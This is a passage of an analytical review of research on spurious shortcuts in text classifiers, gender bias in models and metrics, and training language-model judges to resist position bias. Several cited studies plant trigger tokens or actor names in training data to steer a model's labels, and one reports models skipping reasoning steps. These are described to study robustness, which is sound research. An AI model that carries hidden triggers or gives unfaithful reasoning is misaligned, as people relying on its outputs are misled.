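Masking hides the shortcuts from the classifier during training, during use, or both. The search for shortcuts is automatic, but Wang and colleagues masked only the words that annotators had confirmed. Without that check, masking the film list would have hidden about two genuine words for every shortcut.

They first tested whether masking helps a classifier trained on one kind of review to handle another. The figures are accuracies in percent.

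| Trained on → tested on | No masking | Masked in use | Masked in training | Masked in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films → kitchen | 87.43 | 87.50 | 87.72 | 87.76 |
| Films → electronics | 84.30 | 83.96 | 84.13 | 83.74 |
| Kitchen → films | 71.45 | 71.56 | 72.82 | 72.82 |
| Kitchen → electronics | 98.22 | 98.07 | 98.60 | 98.62 |
| Electronics → films | 73.05 | 72.94 | 74.08 | 74.08 |
| Electronics → kitchen | 98.79 | 98.77 | 98.79 | 98.80 |

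The changes range from −0.56 to +1.37 points. The only gains above one point come from masking during training when a classifier trained on product reviews is tested on film reviews, where it had the most room to improve. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

A second test used kitchen reviews that contain a shortcut and that the original classifier had misclassified. Its accuracy on them is therefore 0.0, and this rises to 0.18 when the shortcuts are masked at test time and to 0.24 when they are masked during training. The table doesn't specify whether these figures are fractions or percentages, and the neighbouring column is in percent. They are probably fractions, because accuracies of 0.18% and 0.24% would require at least 1,600 misclassified reviews. The classifier was wrong on only 0.85% of reviews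 with shortcuts, so there would have to be nearly 200,000 such reviews, but the kitchen development set has only 10,000 reviews in total.

The classifier retrained with masking corrected 24% of the errors, but accuracy on all the reviews with shortcuts stayed at 99.15%. It must therefore have made about as many new errors as it corrected. Any retrained classifier will correct some of its predecessor's mistakes, so the comparison needed a second classifier retrained without masking.

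The results on surgeons and physicians matter most for fairness.

| Masking | Accuracy on men (%) | Accuracy on women (%) | Gap (points) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| In use | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| In training | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
| In both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Masking in training nearly closes the gap, but by making the classifier 7.1 points worse for women and slightly worse for men. Wang and colleagues write that performance "might degrade slightly" as models learn more robust features, but the overall loss of 4.8 points is more than slight. The last row also casts doubt on their explanation. If the classifier had become fairer because it learned to do without gender words, the gap should have stayed small when those words were hidden in use as well. Instead, the gap returned to 4.60 and accuracy recovered.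 The small gap may therefore arise because a classifier trained without "she" and "he" then encounters them in use.

With masking in both phases, accuracy fell by only 0.12 points. When Pruthi and colleagues anonymised the gender pronouns, the accuracy of their own models fell from 96.4% to 93.8%. The mask may have left some gender words in place, or BERT may have used other signs of gender in the biographies, as Wang's image classifiers did after she balanced their labels.

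Equal accuracy for men and women is also a weak measure of fairness here. The dataset contains so few female surgeons that a classifier can score well on women by calling nearly all of them physicians. The shortcut harms female surgeons and male physicians, and the paper gives no separate accuracy for them. Swapping the pronouns in each biography and counting changed predictions would be a more direct test.

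### Attention as evidence

The procedure starts from attention scores, and researchers have long disputed whether these explain a model's decisions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, cites four studies that concluded that standard attention methods cannot provide true explanations. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes work in which some of BERT's attention heads, parallel units that each compute their own weights, tracked grammatical relations or fixed distances between words. But a head that tracks grammar may give a word a high weight for reasons unrelated to the label.

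Using the same surgeon and physician data, Pruthi and colleagues showed that words can receive almost no attention and still influence a model's predictions. They added a penalty to the training loss that grew with the attention on gender words. In a simple model, the share of attention on these words fell from 51.4% to 1.3%, while accuracy only fell from 96.3% to 96.2%. The model still used gender, but people who looked at its attention scores believed that it did not. Wang and her co-authors cite this work and acknowledge the problem, though their own classifiers had no penalty to hide which words they used. Pruthi and colleagues also point out that the final layer's representation of a word already contains information from its neighbours, which applies more directly to Wang's classifiers. Attention on a word in that layer may really be attention on the word beside it, and this could be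 why "is" ranks third among the top words printed for Yelp.

Wang and colleagues answer the objection by repeating the procedure with integrated gradients. This method moves the input in small steps from a blank text to the real one and adds up how strongly each word affects the output along the way. Precision in the top 50 was 0.34 on films and 0.60 on Yelp, compared with 0.32 and 0.56 for attention, so the results don't depend on attention alone. But the two methods may have found different words despite their similar precision, and integrated gradients can also be unreliable.

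Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial tokens that determined the label in part of the training data. The trained models scored at least 99.7% on texts where only those tokens gave the answer, so the researchers knew which words an explanation method should identify. Some of the most popular versions of the standard methods for ranking words by importance did poorly even on simple shortcuts. In one film review, four methods applied to the same BERT model ranked the word "eastwood" anywhere from most to least important.

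The swapping step protects against errors in the attention-based word list better than integrated gradients does, because it tests the classifier's behaviour directly. It can remove a word that was wrongly included in the list, but it can't recover one that was left out.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), Eshuijs, Shihan Wang (Utrecht University) and Fokkens call the 2022 method "a first step towards automatic shortcut detection" and try to fix how it scores words. They select the attention heads that push the answer towards one label. For each word, they multiply the attention it gets from such a head by how much evidence for a label the head would pass on from that word. A word that gets a lot of attention but carries no information about the label scores close to zero. On planted shortcuts, this score separated the misleading names from ordinary ones better than integrated gradients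 did.

### When removing a feature does harm

Removing a shortcut can reduce accuracy, even when the shortcut has been correctly identified. Khani and Liang (2020) explain why with a small example in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. Suppose the correct answer is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are genuine features, and a spurious feature equals $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

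Without $s$, the model learns $2z_1$ and gives $z_2$ no weight. With $s$, it learns $z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The correct weight on $z_2$ is 2, so using $s$ brings the model much closer to the truth if $\alpha$ is 1.5, but takes it further away if $\alpha$ is −1. Using the spurious feature amounts to guessing about what the training data never showed, so removing it can help or hurt depending on the texts the model is later used on.

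Khani and Liang found the same trade-off in a classifier of toxic comments. Removing identity terms such as "gay" lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. But when they counted a comment as correct only if the classifier still got it right after every change of identity term, the original classifier scored 74.9%, and the one without the terms stayed at 89.0%. Removing the terms lowered accuracy by 40 points on toxic comments containing "gay" and raised it by 19 points on harmless ones. They also showed that removing one spurious feature can make a model rely more on another, which is another possible reason why the gender gap remained after masking in both phases.

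Their partial remedy is to have the original model label extra texts, then train a model without the feature on those labels. This brought accuracy on toxic comments back to 89.6%. Masking may not be the only option. *DBR* (2025), a training method that reduces a model's reliance on shortcuts, improved accuracy on unfamiliar data in three language tasks with little loss on familiar data.

Another objection is to dividing words into genuine and spurious. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that no single word should settle a label, because even "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. In their ideal dataset, each label is equally likely given any one word. The choices people make when creating real datasets upset this balance. If writers start from that balance and discard a proportion $r$ of the negative texts that contain "amazing", the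 share of positive texts among the remaining texts with that word is $1/(2-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the share is two thirds, and collecting more data in the same way won't change it.

By this standard, "terrible" is as spurious as "Spielberg", so Wang's pipeline has no genuine words to separate from spurious ones. But Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful for building an accurate classifier. Their standard suits a test of whether a machine understands language, a more demanding goal than Wang's.

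*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) draws a distinction that is more useful for masking. A word's necessity is how likely the correct label is to change if the word is replaced, and its sufficiency is how likely the word is to produce the label when added to another text. "Spielberg" is low on both. "Not" is low on sufficiency but often high on necessity, because the meaning of "the differential will ___ grow" depends on the missing word. Removing a planted "!!" from a model's internal representations barely affected accuracy, but removing the word overlap between two sentences, which is often necessary, caused a large drop.

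Wang's annotators were asked whether a word determines a review's sentiment by itself, but masking a word is safe only when the sentiment depends little on it. The shortcuts they confirmed for Yelp include "cannot". That word doesn't determine sentiment by itself, but masking it in "I cannot recommend this place" removes the criticism. The list also includes "watering", which probably comes from "mouth-watering". Also asking whether the sentiment would change without the word would have caught such cases.

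### Shortcuts in current language models

Single words can still mislead a language model trained to classify texts. Eshuijs and colleagues used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and planted one actor's name in positive film reviews and another's in negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% to 54.3% when the name planted in negative reviews replaced the original. A few attention heads in the later layers responded to the name and pushed the answer towards a label before the model had processed the whole review. Switching off these heads cut the average accuracy loss from mismatched names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than one point. This method leaves the name in the text available to the model, but Eshuijs and colleagues warn that other heads can compensate for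 those switched off.

In newer and larger models, researchers mostly study shortcuts that don't depend on any single word. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and models built to compare texts by meaning. They gave each model a sentence, a paraphrase, and a third sentence that shares most of the original's words but means something else. They then checked whether the model's internal representation of the original was closer to the paraphrase than to the third sentence. The models built to compare texts were nearly perfect when the third sentence named a different person or thing, but did poorly when it changed only a colour, a size, or who did what to whom. Shared wording still distorts these representations, and masking any one of the shared words would not remove the distortion.

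Shortcuts also affect reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models trained to work out $(a - b) \times c$ step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 38. When $c$ is 0, the answer is 0 whatever $a$ and $b$ are. The models skipped the intermediate step more often for this and two other convenient values of $c$. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, reports that models often jump from a question to an associated fact without following the steps between. In one study it covers, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed questions that allowed such jumps.

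Single-word shortcuts are no longer the main concern for general-purpose language models, though they still are for classifiers trained on a narrow set of labelled texts. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) lists six kinds of shortcut that Yuan and colleagues found in large language models in 2024. Only negation often comes down to a single word. Three others involve wording or phrases that two texts share, and the remaining two are style and position. Wang and colleagues suggest extending their method to phrases by adding up attention scores. This would not cover the position of an answer, which can sway a language model choosing between two answers, because position involves no words to score or mask.

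## From robust classifiers to models that evaluate other models

After joining Meta, Wang worked increasingly on evaluation, first on the datasets and metrics that researchers use to score models, and then on language models that act as judges. Irrelevant features can also distort evaluation. A model can score well on a flawed benchmark by relying on them, and if a judge relies on them, the models it helps to train can learn to do the same.

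### Shortcuts in benchmarks and metrics

In *Text Characterization Toolkit*, Simig, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that a single accuracy figure is not enough to evaluate a model, because popular datasets are "rife with biases, dataset artefacts and spurious correlations". An artefact is a pattern that comes from how people made the dataset. Their software computes 61 characteristics of a text, such as sentence length and how concrete the words are, and relates them to a model's accuracy.

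In one demonstration, they used these characteristics to predict when OPT, a Meta language model, would choose the right ending for a short text from four options. OPT was right 90% of the time on the questions predicted to be easiest and less than 40% on those predicted to be hardest. It did better when the correct ending had short words and the wrong endings had long ones. Simig and colleagues infer that word length by itself helps to predict which ending is correct. But their regression predicted OPT's success, so the shortcut may be in the model rather than the benchmark, with OPT favouring endings with short words whether or not they are correct.

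Another demonstration connects Wang's work on evaluation to her work on gender bias by using WinoBias, a gender bias test she had helped create. Simig and colleagues scored occupations and pronouns by gender, and found that a coreference system became less accurate as the gap between the two scores grew.

Benchmarks still contain such artefacts. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) audits ten sets of scientific documents used to test whether software can recognise machine-written text. A simple classifier that used only surface features, not content, matched or beat the winners of the corresponding competitions. In some sets, the main clue was whitespace left over from collecting the human documents. Whether a detector could use this clue depended on how it split text into tokens, so a benchmark can contain a shortcut that a particular model does not use.

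The scoring method can be biased as well. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied CLIPScore, which uses the pretrained model CLIP to score how well a caption matches an image. They collected 92,049 images of men and women covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. Each image had two captions that differed only in the gender they named, and the metric should give the correct one a higher score. For one picture of a male nurse, CLIPScore gave "a man who is a nurse" 0.67 and "a woman who is a nurse" 0.71.

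Qiu and colleagues called a profession, activity or object biased if CLIPScore's accuracy differed significantly between images of men and images of women. By this measure 54.86% were biased, or 50.86% excluding the 15 with very unequal numbers of men and women. Gender is relevant in this test because the picture shows which caption is right, but whether people associate the profession with men or women should not matter.

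They then tested whether the bias would affect captioning models. When they corrected wrong gender words in one model's captions, CLIPScore still rated the uncorrected model higher in 53.7% of cases. They also trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely, with CLIPScore as the reward. Its gender errors rose from 6.3% to 6.8% on their own images and from 1.4% to 1.6% on COCO. They call both increases significant, but the confidence intervals for COCO, 0.92–1.88% and 1.12–2.08%, overlap heavily. The evidence that training passes on the bias therefore comes mainly from the result on their own images, and the effect is small.

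Their remedy adds CLIPScore to CIDEr, which measures how many word sequences a caption shares with reference captions. The combined score showed no gender bias on their dataset and agreed with human ratings better than either metric alone. But the reference captions in the bias test name the correct gender, so CIDEr was very likely to score the correct caption higher. For the male nurse, it scored the correct caption 4.0 points higher, a margin about 95 times as large as CLIPScore's in favour of the wrong one. Adding CIDEr therefore outweighs the gender bias in CLIPScore but doesn't remove it, and the method only works for images that already have reference captions.

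Qiu and colleagues cite two of Wang's gender-bias papers and warn that biased metrics could amplify bias when one model's judgments are used to train another. By then Wang was also working on models that produce such judgments.

### Training a judge on answers to a different question

In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a fairly small language model to criticise other models' answers. Its training data came from comments on Stack Exchange and Reddit and from 1,317 examples annotated by experts. They had people and OpenAI's GPT-4 evaluate the criticism. Using GPT-4 this way is an example of LLM-as-a-judge, in which a language model scores an answer or picks the better of two.

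Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge without any human preference labels. Each round works as follows:

1. A language model answers an instruction $x$. Its answer, $y^w$, is the intended winner.
2. The model writes a related but different instruction $x'$ and answers that instead. This answer, $y^l$, is the intended loser, because it should suit $x'$ but not $x$.
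3. A judge sees $x$ with the two answers in random order, and writes its reasoning and a verdict. It does this 15 times.
4. A program keeps one correct verdict with its reasoning, or discards the pair if every verdict was wrong.
5. The original model trains on the verdicts kept, and becomes the judge for the next round.

For example, if $x$ is a request for a summary of a lease for the tenant and $x'$ is a request for one for the landlord, an excellent answer to $x'$ is a poor answer to $x$. The original model was Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Another model, Mixtral, generated the answers and the first round of verdicts, and Llama generated the verdicts on its own training pairs after that.

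On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, the score rose from 75.4 to 83.9 after one round and 88.3 after five. The same procedure with human-labelled pairs reached 87.0. Asking a model directly for a bad answer produced a score of only 80.7 after one round. Safety rose from 69.2 to 91.5, but reasoning rose only from 78.5 to 81.0, even though all the training instructions came from a reasoning category. On MT-Bench, agreement with human judges rose slightly, from 77.8% to 78.9%.

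The answer meant to be worse is not always worse. In one of the paper's training examples, the task is to find the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers give 35% and show the same calculation, but one calls it a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. The judge finds both accurate and picks the first for its wording. Wang and colleagues report no human check of how often the answer meant to be worse actually is, and *CAT-Gen* also lacked such a check. The improvement on RewardBench suggests that enough of the labels were right for the judge to learn from them.

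Judges also show position bias, a tendency to change their verdict when the same two answers appear in the other order. Wang and colleagues tested for it by showing judges every pair of answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset rated by people, in both orders. The last column below gives the share of pairs judged correctly in only one order. It is twice the difference between the other two columns, because each such pair adds half as much to average accuracy as a pair judged correctly in both orders.

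| Judge | Average accuracy (%) | Correct in both orders (%) | Correct in only one order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.5 | 56.5 | 18.0 |
| After round 1 | 68.4 | 59.4 | 18.0 |
| After round 4 | 71.4 | 61.9 | 19.0 |
| After round 5 | 71.0 | 60.6 | 20.8 |

The judge became more accurate, but its verdicts changed with the order of the answers at least as often as before. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, because the judge's wording was partly random in this test. On RewardBench, where the wording was not random, the final judge scored 85.5% when the better answer always came first and 91.1% when it always came last.

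This happened even though the prompt told the judge to avoid position bias and each position won equally often in the training data. Balanced data doesn't teach a model to prefer one position, but it doesn't penalise a preference the model already has. A judge that always picks the second answer is right half the time, and step 4 can keep those correct verdicts. Wang had encountered a similar problem with images, where balancing men and women across labels did not reduce bias amplification.

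### Rewarding correct verdicts in both orders

Wang's next papers on judges kept the artificial pairs but changed the training. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025), with Wang as last author, describes a judge trained to write an evaluation plan before carrying it out. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same data with reinforcement learning and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

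The data consist of 17,000 pairs made by altering instructions and 5,000 pairs of answers to mathematics problems. In the mathematics pairs the loser reaches the wrong result, so its label is more secure. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and the basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. To reduce position bias, Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a consistency reward. If $J(x, a, b)$ is the answer the judge chooses when $a$ comes first, the reward is 1 only if

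$$J(x, a, b) = J(x, b, a) = y^w$$

A judge that always picks the second answer gets the basic reward half the time but never the consistency reward, and a judge that is consistently wrong gets neither.

Whitehouse and colleagues compared the versions on a model with 8 billion parameters. JudgeBench contains 350 difficult pairs of answers, and PPE Correctness contains 12,700 pairs from tasks with checkable answers. All scores are percentages.

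| 8B judge | JudgeBench: correct in both orders | JudgeBench: verdict changed | PPE: correct in both orders | PPE: verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.3 | 37.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Trained on one random order | 36.6 | 32.9 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Trained on both orders | 42.0 | 27.7 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Trained with consistency reward | 45.4 | 26.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

The consistency reward had its clearest effect on PPE, where the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the responses fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. Accuracy in a single order did not improve there, so the gain came from making correct verdicts less dependent on position. On JudgeBench, the reward added 3.4 points, or only about 12 pairs.

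J1-Llama-70B, the larger model, scored 60.0 on JudgeBench, counting only pairs judged correctly in both orders. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model it started from, scored 48.6. This improvement is not evidence for the consistency reward, because the paper lists the 70B judge as trained on both orders and reports the reward's effect only for the 8B model. The 70B judge still changed its verdict on 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs. It also improved from 69.5 to 82.7 on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle differences in content and are not swayed by style.

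Whitehouse and colleagues also removed position by training a judge to score one answer at a time. The 8B version gave the better JudgeBench answer a higher score in 57.7% of pairs, compared with 45.4% for the best judge that compared two answers. At 70B, both approaches scored 60.0. But scoring answers separately can remove useful information along with the irrelevant feature, as masking words can for a classifier. The judge can no longer compare the answers directly and sometimes gives both the same score. On a set of human preferences, the 70B version scored 50.6, against 66.3 for the judge that saw both answers, although averaging 32 scores per answer raised it to 65.1.

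### How far the comparison with the robustness papers goes

The toolkit and the captioning study both cite Tianlu Wang's work on gender bias, but neither cites *CAT-Gen* or the 2022 paper on shortcuts. The two judge papers, *Self-Taught Evaluators* and *J1*, don't cite those robustness papers either. They do cite a method by Xuezhi Wang, who co-wrote both robustness papers, but they use it to combine several verdicts by majority vote. Tianlu Wang's homepage does not mention judges, but its list of papers ends in 2022.

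*ALERT*, a 2023 paper Wang co-wrote, also uses the term robustness. Its abstract, on the ACL Anthology page *Tianlu Wang*, reports that fine-tuned language models tend to overfit to a prompt's template, which "hurts the robustness of models". The concern is still irrelevant features, but the paper tests reasoning, not judges. A direct line from *CAT-Gen* to the judges is therefore an interpretation based on their methods, not a connection made in these papers.

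The methods are similar in that both use a program to create examples whose labels are supposed to be known in advance, which avoids paying people to label them. CAT-Gen changes a review's product category and assumes that the sentiment stays the same. *Self-Taught Evaluators* changes the instruction so that a good answer becomes a bad one. Both fail when the change doesn't have the intended effect, as with the shirt that is "not as predictable as pictured" and the two answers of 35%. But the methods train opposite skills, since a sentiment classifier should ignore the new category and a judge should notice the new instruction.

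The consistency reward is closer to the idea of robustness in Wang's earlier papers, except that it varies the order of two answers instead of a product category or a pronoun's gender. Order is much easier to vary, because a program can swap two answers without changing their wording or which one is better. Turning a knife review into a phone-case review changes words that may carry the opinion.

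Gender is also hard to isolate, especially in photographs. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (ICCV 2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from one other feature of an image. On a version of COCO with gender labels, the classifiers guessed correctly 76.3% of the time from the list of objects alone and 60.9% of the time from the background alone. This resembles the leakage test that Wang and colleagues used in 2018, but Hirota and colleagues applied it to the benchmarks that measure gender bias.

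Hirota and colleagues then altered the images slightly and measured the bias of several models again. Hiding 10% of the objects changed the bias score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20.1% on average, and lightly blurring the background changed it by 166% on one benchmark. These percentages are relative to the original score, so a large one can be a small shift if that score was close to zero. They still show that a difference in a model's results between images of men and women may not be due to gender. The same caution applies to the captioning study, which compared CLIPScore's accuracy on different photographs of men and women. Hirota and colleagues consider it infeasible to remove every such feature from a benchmark, and recommend reporting how much a bias score changes when those features change.

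Judges have the same difficulty with features other than order. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studies language bias in judges that compare two answers. Translating an answer can change how clear or accurate it is, so a different verdict on the translation isn't necessarily a mistake.
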